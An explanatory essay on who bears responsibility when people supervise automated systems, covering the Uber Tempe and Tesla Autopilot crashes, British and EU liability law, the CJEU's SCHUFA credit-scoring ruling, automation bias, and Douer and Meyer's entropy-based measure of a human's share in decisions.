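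## Cars with a human supervisor: the Tempe death and the Tesla Autopilot verdict

Like a Patriot crew in automatic mode, a person who supervises a self-driving car must watch a machine that nearly always works and correct it within seconds when it doesn't. In two fatal American crashes, the supervisor was not watching. Prosecutors charged the supervisor but not the company, Uber, over the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. A jury ordered the carmaker Tesla to pay $243 million over the 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida.

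### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber was testing its self-driving software on public roads in Tempe, using Volvos it had fitted with extra sensors. On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel of one of them. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9.58 p.m. the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across the road 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk.

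The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The table below simplifies the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified Herzberg as | Where it predicted she would go | What it did |
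|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Nothing |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns | Nothing |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere | Nothing |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Nothing |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
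| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software used their data poorly. It predicted an object's movement from the object's type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the type. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it treated her as a new object with no history, even though her positions over those seconds formed a line across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

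Uber's engineers had worried that the car might brake hard for hazards that did not exist, so they programmed a one-second delay in which the software would check the hazard and the operator could take over. Nothing told the operator that the delay had begun. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. In Tempe, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision by the time the delay ended, so the software did not brake hard.

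The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber did this because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results probably slightly overstate how well the system would have performed, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

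Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact, just before the sensors detected Herzberg, and looked up again about one second before impact. She turned the wheel two hundredths of a second before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. Footage from a camera inside the car shows that she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for nearly eleven minutes, or 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react to prevent the crash.

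### What Uber had decided beforehand

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record the software's mistakes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person and supplied a tablet to simplify the recording. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that employees remember managers demanding that they "crush miles", and that by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. Some staff thought Uber wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, but the company denies that cost was a factor.

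Operators found it harder to resist using their phones once nobody was sitting beside them. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. More operators probably broke it, because supervisors seldom reviewed the camera footage unless someone had reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever checked Vasquez's footage. The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

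Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers a warning about the car programme. According to Wired, he complained that some operators seemed poorly trained and that cars were being damaged nearly every other day. He urged the company to put a second operator back in each car and to run far fewer cars.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor assessment of risk and weak oversight of operators, Arizona's light regulation, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with her judgement possibly impaired by methamphetamine. It also faulted Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to supervise a machine less carefully because it seldom fails. Bruce Landsberg,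 the board's vice chairman, called the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place".

The but-for test does little to distinguish Vasquez from Uber, even though Vasquez's lapse came seconds before the death and Uber's decisions came months before it. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road, or if Uber had left Volvo's automatic emergency braking on. Uber later simulated the crash with improved software that kept an object's history when it reclassified the object and allowed for people crossing anywhere. In the simulation, the car started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and did not hit Herzberg.

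### One prosecution

The county attorney's office responsible for Tempe had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, a prosecutor in a neighbouring county. Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but did not explain why. She sent the case back and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see.

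In September 2020 the original office charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on an Arizona law journal's website. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the hearing. The prosecutor argued that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so a crash was bound to happen eventually.

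The two sides also disagreed about what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said the television show was playing on her personal phone, on the passenger seat, while she read messages from Uber staff on a work phone on her knee. NTSB investigators concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. She pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide which account was right.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, as Fortune (2019) reported, and closed its testing programme in Arizona. But prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Similarly, in 2022 Californian prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after his car ran a red light on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and killed two people.

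### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued that human operators can play a similar role in automated systems. When such a system fails, the nearest operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, even if he or she had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense.

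One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish points out that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter, and that the operators made bad decisions because the instruments gave them bad information.

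She also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, so the autopilot disengaged and the pilots had to take control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The two pilots' control sticks were not linked, so neither could feel what the other was doing. At one point the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

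Elish thinks such operators are more than scapegoats, because the blame falls on them as a result of how engineers and regulators define a system's job. An autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, by that standard the autopilot worked correctly and only the pilot was at fault.

Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its screen indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians delivered another. Blame went mainly to the manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way of knowing anything was wrong, and that the press reported the accidents only after months of inquiries. She expects moral crumple zones to form when an accident is sudden and public and the operator appears to have had a chance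 to prevent it.

### Was Vasquez a scapegoat?

The Tempe crash had both features. Within days, news programmes were repeatedly showing footage of Vasquez looking down and then gasping, and the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. The crash also fits Elish's account of certification. The car reported no fault in its sensors or software that night, and it delayed braking because its engineers had designed it to. If a car is designed to rely on a person to handle every emergency, any emergency that ends badly will look like that person's failure.

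But Vasquez had more control than the operators in Elish's other examples. The pilots of flight 447 were in a confusing cockpit, trying to save the aircraft. Vasquez had a clear view and ordinary brakes, and she was not allowed to use her phone. If the NTSB is right about the streaming, she meets the usual conditions for blame, since she could have watched the road and knew why it mattered.

Suppose Vasquez had been watching the road carefully instead of her phone, and Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked lorry 1.2 seconds before the impact. The software would still have held back the brakes, and Vasquez would almost certainly have reacted too late. Blaming her for that death would clearly make her a moral crumple zone.

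Her defenders can reply that the real case is closer to the imagined one than it looks. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and the car had signaled Vasquez to take over only once in 39 minutes. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing this weakness at length and then naming Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. The estimate of two to four seconds is also for an attentive driver, and people supervising a self-driving car tend to react more slowly than people who are driving.

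This reply is more convincing for a supervisor whose mind wandered than for one who watched a television show. It would be unfair to punish someone for failing to concentrate perfectly for hours, but putting on a programme is a choice, and most people in her position could have resisted it. But the complacency research strengthens the case against Uber. If supervisors predictably stop paying attention, a company that relies on one supervisor, disables the backup brakes and rarely checks the cameras can foresee roughly what will happen. Uber had caught 18 operators with their phones and had Miller's email.

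So Vasquez deserved some blame as the last link in the causal chain, but she was also in part a crumple zone, because she took blame that belonged to others. On Kiener's view both can be true, since her guilt did not make Uber's managers any less responsible for the conditions in which she worked.

It is harder to say why prosecutors charged only her. Polk gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether Uber's causal distance from the crash affected the decision. A simpler explanation is that a case against one person with a phone is easier to prove. At Uber, engineers chose the braking delay and managers removed the second operator, and perhaps no single employee was careless enough to have committed a crime. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this difficulty the problem of many hands.

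### The Autopilot crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee (not Christal McGee, the driver in the Snapchat case) was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Its owners were standing beside it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

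Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla in federal court. Tesla blamed the crash solely on McGee's reckless driving. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he was not looking at the road. According to Carscoops, Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers".

The plaintiffs agreed that McGee had been careless, but they blamed Tesla for it. They said Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. Their lead lawyer told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" misled people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

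In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury reasoned that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make drivers inattentive.

McGee's act came after Tesla's and was much closer to the death, but it did not break the causal chain. This fits Hart and Honoré's view, because dropping a phone and groping for it is careless, not a deliberate choice to cause harm. Another reason is that the plaintiffs' complaint about Autopilot was that it encouraged people to stop watching. If that is what makes a product dangerous, its maker can hardly be excused because a driver stopped watching.

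Tesla's best answer is that McGee was pressing the accelerator. A driver who does that has taken over part of the driving, so his mistake looks more like ordinary distraction than trust in a machine. A driver without Autopilot might have dropped a phone and caused the same crash. The jury had to decide whether McGee would have looked away for so long if he had not believed the car would protect him, which no data recorder can show.

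### How 33 per cent became $243 million

Under comparative fault, a jury divides 100 percent of the responsibility among the parties at fault. In Florida, the jury can assign a percentage to someone who is no longer in the case, such as McGee. Each defendant then pays only its own percentage of the compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the victims' losses.

The jury put those losses at about $129 million, divided as follows.

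| | Benavides's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole loss | $59.0 million | $70.0 million | $129.0 million |
| McGee's 67 per cent | $39.5 million | $46.9 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's 33 per cent | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200.0 million |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6 million |

McGee does not owe the $86.4 million, because he had already settled. A private driver is unlikely to have had close to that much money, so the victims bear most of the shortfall. Under joint and several liability, which some other states still use, the victims could have collected the whole $129 million from Tesla, and Tesla would have had to recover what it could from McGee.

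Each percentage point of fault added $1.29 million to Tesla's compensatory damages. Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant and deter others, so the court does not multiply them by the defendant's share of fault. They make up 82 per cent of what Tesla owes. If the jury had found Tesla only 10 per cent responsible and left the punitive award unchanged, Tesla would still have owed about $213 million.

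Tesla's percentage of fault would matter much more under a limit that its supporters want. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes their brief. Three times Tesla's own share of the compensatory damages is about $128 million, which would bring its total to about $170 million. Three times the full compensatory damages is $387 million, which is more than the punitive award, so a limit calculated that way would change nothing. Under the lower limit, each percentage point of fault would cost Tesla $5.16 million, four times as much as before.

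McGee was nearer the crash than Tesla and received twice its share of the responsibility, but he was also more obviously careless. A single verdict cannot show which of these facts the jurors were responding to. Experiments that vary one fact at a time are better suited to that question. Beebee's objection to degrees of causation also applies here, because nothing in the evidence could show that 33 per cent was correct and 30 per cent was not. The figure is a judgement about fairness that the court needs in order to divide the damages.

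Before the trial, Tesla reportedly rejected a $60 million settlement offer. Later in August 2025, its lawyers asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to throw out the verdict. She refused in February 2026, saying the trial evidence "more than supported" the verdict (Claims Journal). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending. In a brief with other business groups, it argues that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry.

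### Britain: naming the responsible party beforehand

In both American cases, lawyers spent years after the crash arguing about who was responsible. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles much of that question in advance. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must agree to take responsibility for how the car drives. This company, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer.

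The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. If it runs a red light or hits someone, the user has committed no driving offence. The user is still responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and must resume driving if the car issues a "transition demand". The demand must leave enough time to respond, and a user who ignores it loses the immunity when that time runs out. The alert that Vasquez heard a fifth of a second before the impact would have come far too late to qualify.

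A regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw its authorisation, and hiding safety information is a crime, but the company does not simply inherit the driver's criminal liability. A victim claims compensation from the car's insurer under an earlier Act, passed in 2018, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian can therefore be paid without first working out whether the software or its maker was to blame.

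All this depends on the legal definition of self-driving. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed. Vasquez's job was to monitor her car in this way, and Tesla's instructions required McGee to do the same. Neither car would have counted as driving itself, so both people would have remained ordinary drivers in law. The Act therefore removes the moral crumple zone only from cars that need no supervisor.

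It does address one cause of the problem by making it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. A name like Autopilot might be hard to defend under that rule.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it needs detailed regulations before it can take effect. In 2025 the government announced that it would bring forward small trials of self-driving taxis and buses to spring 2026 and that it planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

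### The European Union: the victim can claim it all from the maker

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive defines software as a product, including AI systems, whether sold separately or inside a car. Free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so a car sold earlier will stay under the old rules even if it crashes in 2030.

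Liability under the directive is strict, but the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Because this can be very difficult with a neural network, courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

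Under the directive, unlike Florida's rule, a manufacturer's liability to the victim does not shrink because someone else's act also contributed to the harm. If a European court found Autopilot defective and valued the losses as the Florida jury did, Tesla would owe the victims all $129 million, not $42.6 million. McGee's 67 per cent share of responsibility would matter only if Tesla tried to recover money from him afterwards. European courts award much smaller sums for injuries, however, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages. McGee's carelessness could still reduce or defeat a claim for his own injuries.

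The directive also ties liability to control for longer than the old rules did. Manufacturers could traditionally argue that a product was sound when it left the factory. They cannot use this defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update, while the product was still under their control. A carmaker that can change a car's braking software therefore remains responsible for that software years after the sale. To give manufacturers some certainty, lawmakers limited the right to claim, normally to ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to appear.

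The directive mainly covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so it does little about careless deployers or users. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims against them. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had caused what an AI system did or failed to do. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. A person injured because a company supervised its AI system badly must therefore rely on national law, and must usually prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

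## A credit score and the clerk who follows it: when a human step counts

A bank clerk who decides on loans has more time to think than the supervisor of a self-driving car, but may rely just as heavily on a machine, because a credit agency's software has already scored each applicant. If the clerk wrongly refuses someone with a low score, the refusal is the last human act before the harm, and the agency can say that it only supplied information. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that defence in a case about SCHUFA, a large German credit agency.

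### A loan refused on a score

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. To predict whether someone will repay, SCHUFA looks at how people with similar characteristics have behaved. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

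The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU how to read Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This article gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract with the person requires such a decision, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Anyone who makes such decisions must give the people affected "meaningful information about the logic involved".

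SCHUFA argued that it calculated a number and the lender decided. A lender could answer that a member of its staff decided, so the decision was not solely automated. If both were right, Article 22 would protect nobody in OQ's position.

The CJEU held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. On the score's effect, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low.

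The judges also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would not have made a decision, and the lender could not explain it, because lenders generally do not know how the score is calculated. Two companies could then deprive applicants of their right to an explanation by dividing the work between them.

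The ruling therefore attaches legal duties to the earlier step even though a person may act after it. This is compatible with Hart and Honoré's view that a free and informed act breaks the causal chain, since a clerk who does not know what went into a score is poorly informed about what she is doing. But the CJEU reasoned instead from the need to close a gap in protection, and it was deciding who has duties under data protection law, not who must compensate OQ.

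Oddly, the ruling also means that whether SCHUFA has made a decision depends on what lenders do with the score afterwards. If banks began to approve a third of the applicants with low scores, SCHUFA might no longer be deciding anything, even though its software would be doing the same calculation. The court set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

The court also did not ban credit scoring. As the law firm Michalsons notes, it sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption applies. The judges there already had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates the use of scores, not their production.

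### More than a token gesture

A company could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm whatever the software recommends, but regulators anticipated this. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under British guidance, a decision was likewise not exempt merely because a human had "rubber-stamped" it.

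None of the policies Green examined defines "meaningful" precisely, but he finds three requirements in them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. A reviewer can have full formal authority and still spend only twenty seconds on each case, as the officers did in Abraham's account of Lavender.

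Courts have begun to examine what human reviewers actually do. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

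In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on secrecy in credit scoring, the obstacle OQ had faced. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

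An explanation can help an applicant to challenge a score. Whether it helps the clerk to notice a bad one is less certain.

### How well people oversee algorithms

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a clerk misses an obvious fraud that the software did not flag. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's bad advice despite evidence against it, as when a clerk refuses a loan because of an old debt even though the file contains proof of repayment.

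Studies that Green reviews found that experts as well as novices make both kinds of error, and that the errors persist after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. London police officers testing live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Explaining a recommendation often fails to help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more.

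People also reject good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges receive an algorithm's estimate of the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. Judges often detain people whom the algorithm recommends releasing, and some studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. So frequent disagreement with an algorithm does not prove that people are overseeing it well.

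Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven demand meaningful involvement. He argues that they all rely on people being able to oversee algorithms, which people mostly cannot do, and that these policies cause harm because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm.

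One of Green's examples is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but it let judges consult the program in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green points out that a tool can only improve sentences if it changes some of them, so a court should accept that influence if it trusts the tool and exclude the tool if it doesn't.

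Green also objects to who gets the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators were closest to the arrest and could have been more thorough, but he thinks the chief and the companies were more responsible because they had put a system with known faults into use. The investigators became what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the failure of a system that others had chosen to use.

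Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, with evidence that the people meant to oversee it can do so. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. This moves the main check from the moment of decision to months or years earlier, when somebody can still reject the whole system.

One reply is that the evidence is mixed, as Green partly concedes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People also do better if they have to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. Oversight may therefore fail because of how organisations arrange it rather than because people are incapable of it.

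Another reply is that reviewers do more than raise average accuracy. If SCHUFA had confused OQ with someone else, she would have needed a person who could listen to her and correct the file, even if that person's other interventions did slightly more harm than good. Green does not propose abolishing reviewers, but his evidence mostly concerns the accuracy and fairness of decisions, so it is less relevant to this role.

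His remedy is also hard to apply to a private bank, because no council votes on the bank's software. A financial regulator could demand the same evidence, but it would have to know how to test clerks and algorithms together.

### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act goes some way towards meeting Green's concerns. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes most software for scoring the creditworthiness of individuals, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to do the following:

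- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button

A separate article requires the deployer, such as a bank, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act places its duties mainly on companies that make their decisions well before any particular loan is refused. A bank that gives a clerk 300 files a day and a target for speed would struggle to show that it gave her the support she needed for oversight.

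The weakest item on the list is awareness of automation bias. If the bias survives training and direct instructions, knowing about it will probably not remove it. Article 14 also sets no standard for how many of a system's errors an overseer should catch.

Lenders do not have to comply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed these rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The part of the Act that contains Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the delay covers credit assessment. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

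### Measuring the clerk's share

Terms such as "draws strongly" and "meaningful" suggest a quantity that could be measured. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of causal responsibility, by which they mean a person's actual contribution to outcomes. It depends on how well someone who knew only the machine's output could predict the final action. If the prediction would always be right, the person in between has added nothing.

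They measure unpredictability by entropy, a quantity from information theory. For a decision with two possible outcomes, whose probabilities are p and 1 − p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when both outcomes are equally likely. If X is the final decision and Y is the machine's output, then

human share = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X).

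The denominator is the total uncertainty about the decision. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know the machine's output. In the full model, the numerator also accounts for the machine's measurements and intermediate analysis, but this simpler version is enough for a clerk who sees only a recommendation.

Suppose the software recommends approval for 500 of 1,000 applicants, and the clerk overrides approvals as often as rejections. Half the applicants still get a loan, so H(X) is 1. If the clerk overrides the software in 5 per cent of cases, the remaining uncertainty is −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95, which is 0.216 + 0.070, or about 0.29. Since H(X) is 1, dividing by it still gives about 0.29.

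| How often the clerk departs from the recommendation | Decisions changed | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| 1 per cent of cases | 10 | 0.08 |
| 5 per cent | 50 | 0.29 |
| 20 per cent | 200 | 0.72 |
| 50 per cent | 500 | 1 |
| Always | 1,000 | 0 |

In the last two rows, a clerk who departs from the recommendation half the time has a share of 1, because knowing the recommendation doesn't help predict the decision. A clerk who reverses every recommendation has a share of 0, because the decision can be predicted perfectly from the recommendation.

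The share also depends on the proportion of applicants the software recommends for approval. If that proportion rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and the clerk still overrules 5 per cent of the approvals and 5 per cent of the rejections, the share rises from 0.29 to 0.49. The decisions are more predictable overall, so her departures account for a larger part of the uncertainty. A regulator that required a share of at least 0.4 would therefore pass this clerk at a bank where the software recommended 90 per cent of applicants, but not at one where it recommended half.

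Douer and Meyer also write the numerator as H(X, Y) − H(Y), where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the recommendation and the decision taken together. This is a standard identity and gives the same result. (Their 2019 paper misprints the second term as H(X), which happens to make no difference when half the applicants are approved.)

### Sixty students and a coloured square

The formula can describe how a person behaved or predict how a perfectly rational person would behave. Douer and Meyer compared the two in experiments at Tel Aviv University (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019).

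Sixty students played factory inspectors. Each saw a rectangle on a screen and had to decide whether it came from a group of mostly shorter rectangles, which stood for good items, or mostly longer ones, which stood for defective items. The groups overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A small square turned red or green to show how an automated system had classified the item. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

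The groups overlapped a lot for half the students, which made those students weak inspectors, and less for the others. Every student worked with both a weak system that classified 69 per cent of items correctly and a strong one that classified 87 per cent correctly.

In a second experiment, thirty weak inspectors used two strong systems. One was overcautious, catching nearly every defective item but also flagging 65 per cent of the good ones.

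| Experiment | Inspector | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| First | Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| First | Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| First | Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Second | Weak | Strong | 12% | 43% |
| Second | Weak | Strong but overcautious | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between the predicted and measured averages was 0.98, but a correlation can be high even if the predictions are consistently too low. The model badly underestimated the share of weak inspectors with a strong system. These students trusted themselves too much and would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the coloured square.

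This is the opposite of automation bias. The setting may explain part of the difference, because the students could judge a rectangle for themselves and learned after each answer whether they were right. A loan clerk may wait years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and will never learn whether the people she refused would have repaid. The experiments show that people can take on too large or too small a share, but not which mistake a clerk is likely to make.

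In Douer and Meyer's model, the rational human share falls below 20 per cent once a machine is more than twice as good as a person at telling two categories apart, provided both serve the same aims. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". If we ignore reaction time, their measure doesn't depend on whether the person must approve each action or can only stop it, since the person may have the same influence either way.

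The human share can rise again if the machine's designers and its user have different aims. A rational clerk will depart from an excellent score more often if its designers care only about avoiding defaults and she also wants to avoid refusing good customers. So a large human share can be a sign that someone designed the system for a purpose different from the user's.

### Random departures and wise ones

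Two hypothetical clerks each depart from the recommendation in 5 per cent of cases. One reads the files and departs when she finds a mistake, such as a debt that belongs to another person with the same name. The other rolls a twenty-sided die and reverses the recommendation whenever it lands on 1. If their departures are equally common in both directions, both clerks have a share of 0.29. A bank could therefore show regulators a substantial human contribution by having its clerks reverse recommendations at random.

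A third clerk raises a similar problem. She studies every file for an hour and agrees with the software each time because it happens to be right. Her share is 0, the same as for a clerk who signs without looking, yet she would have refused to sign if she had found a mistake. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, her decisions track the relevant reasons, as control requires.

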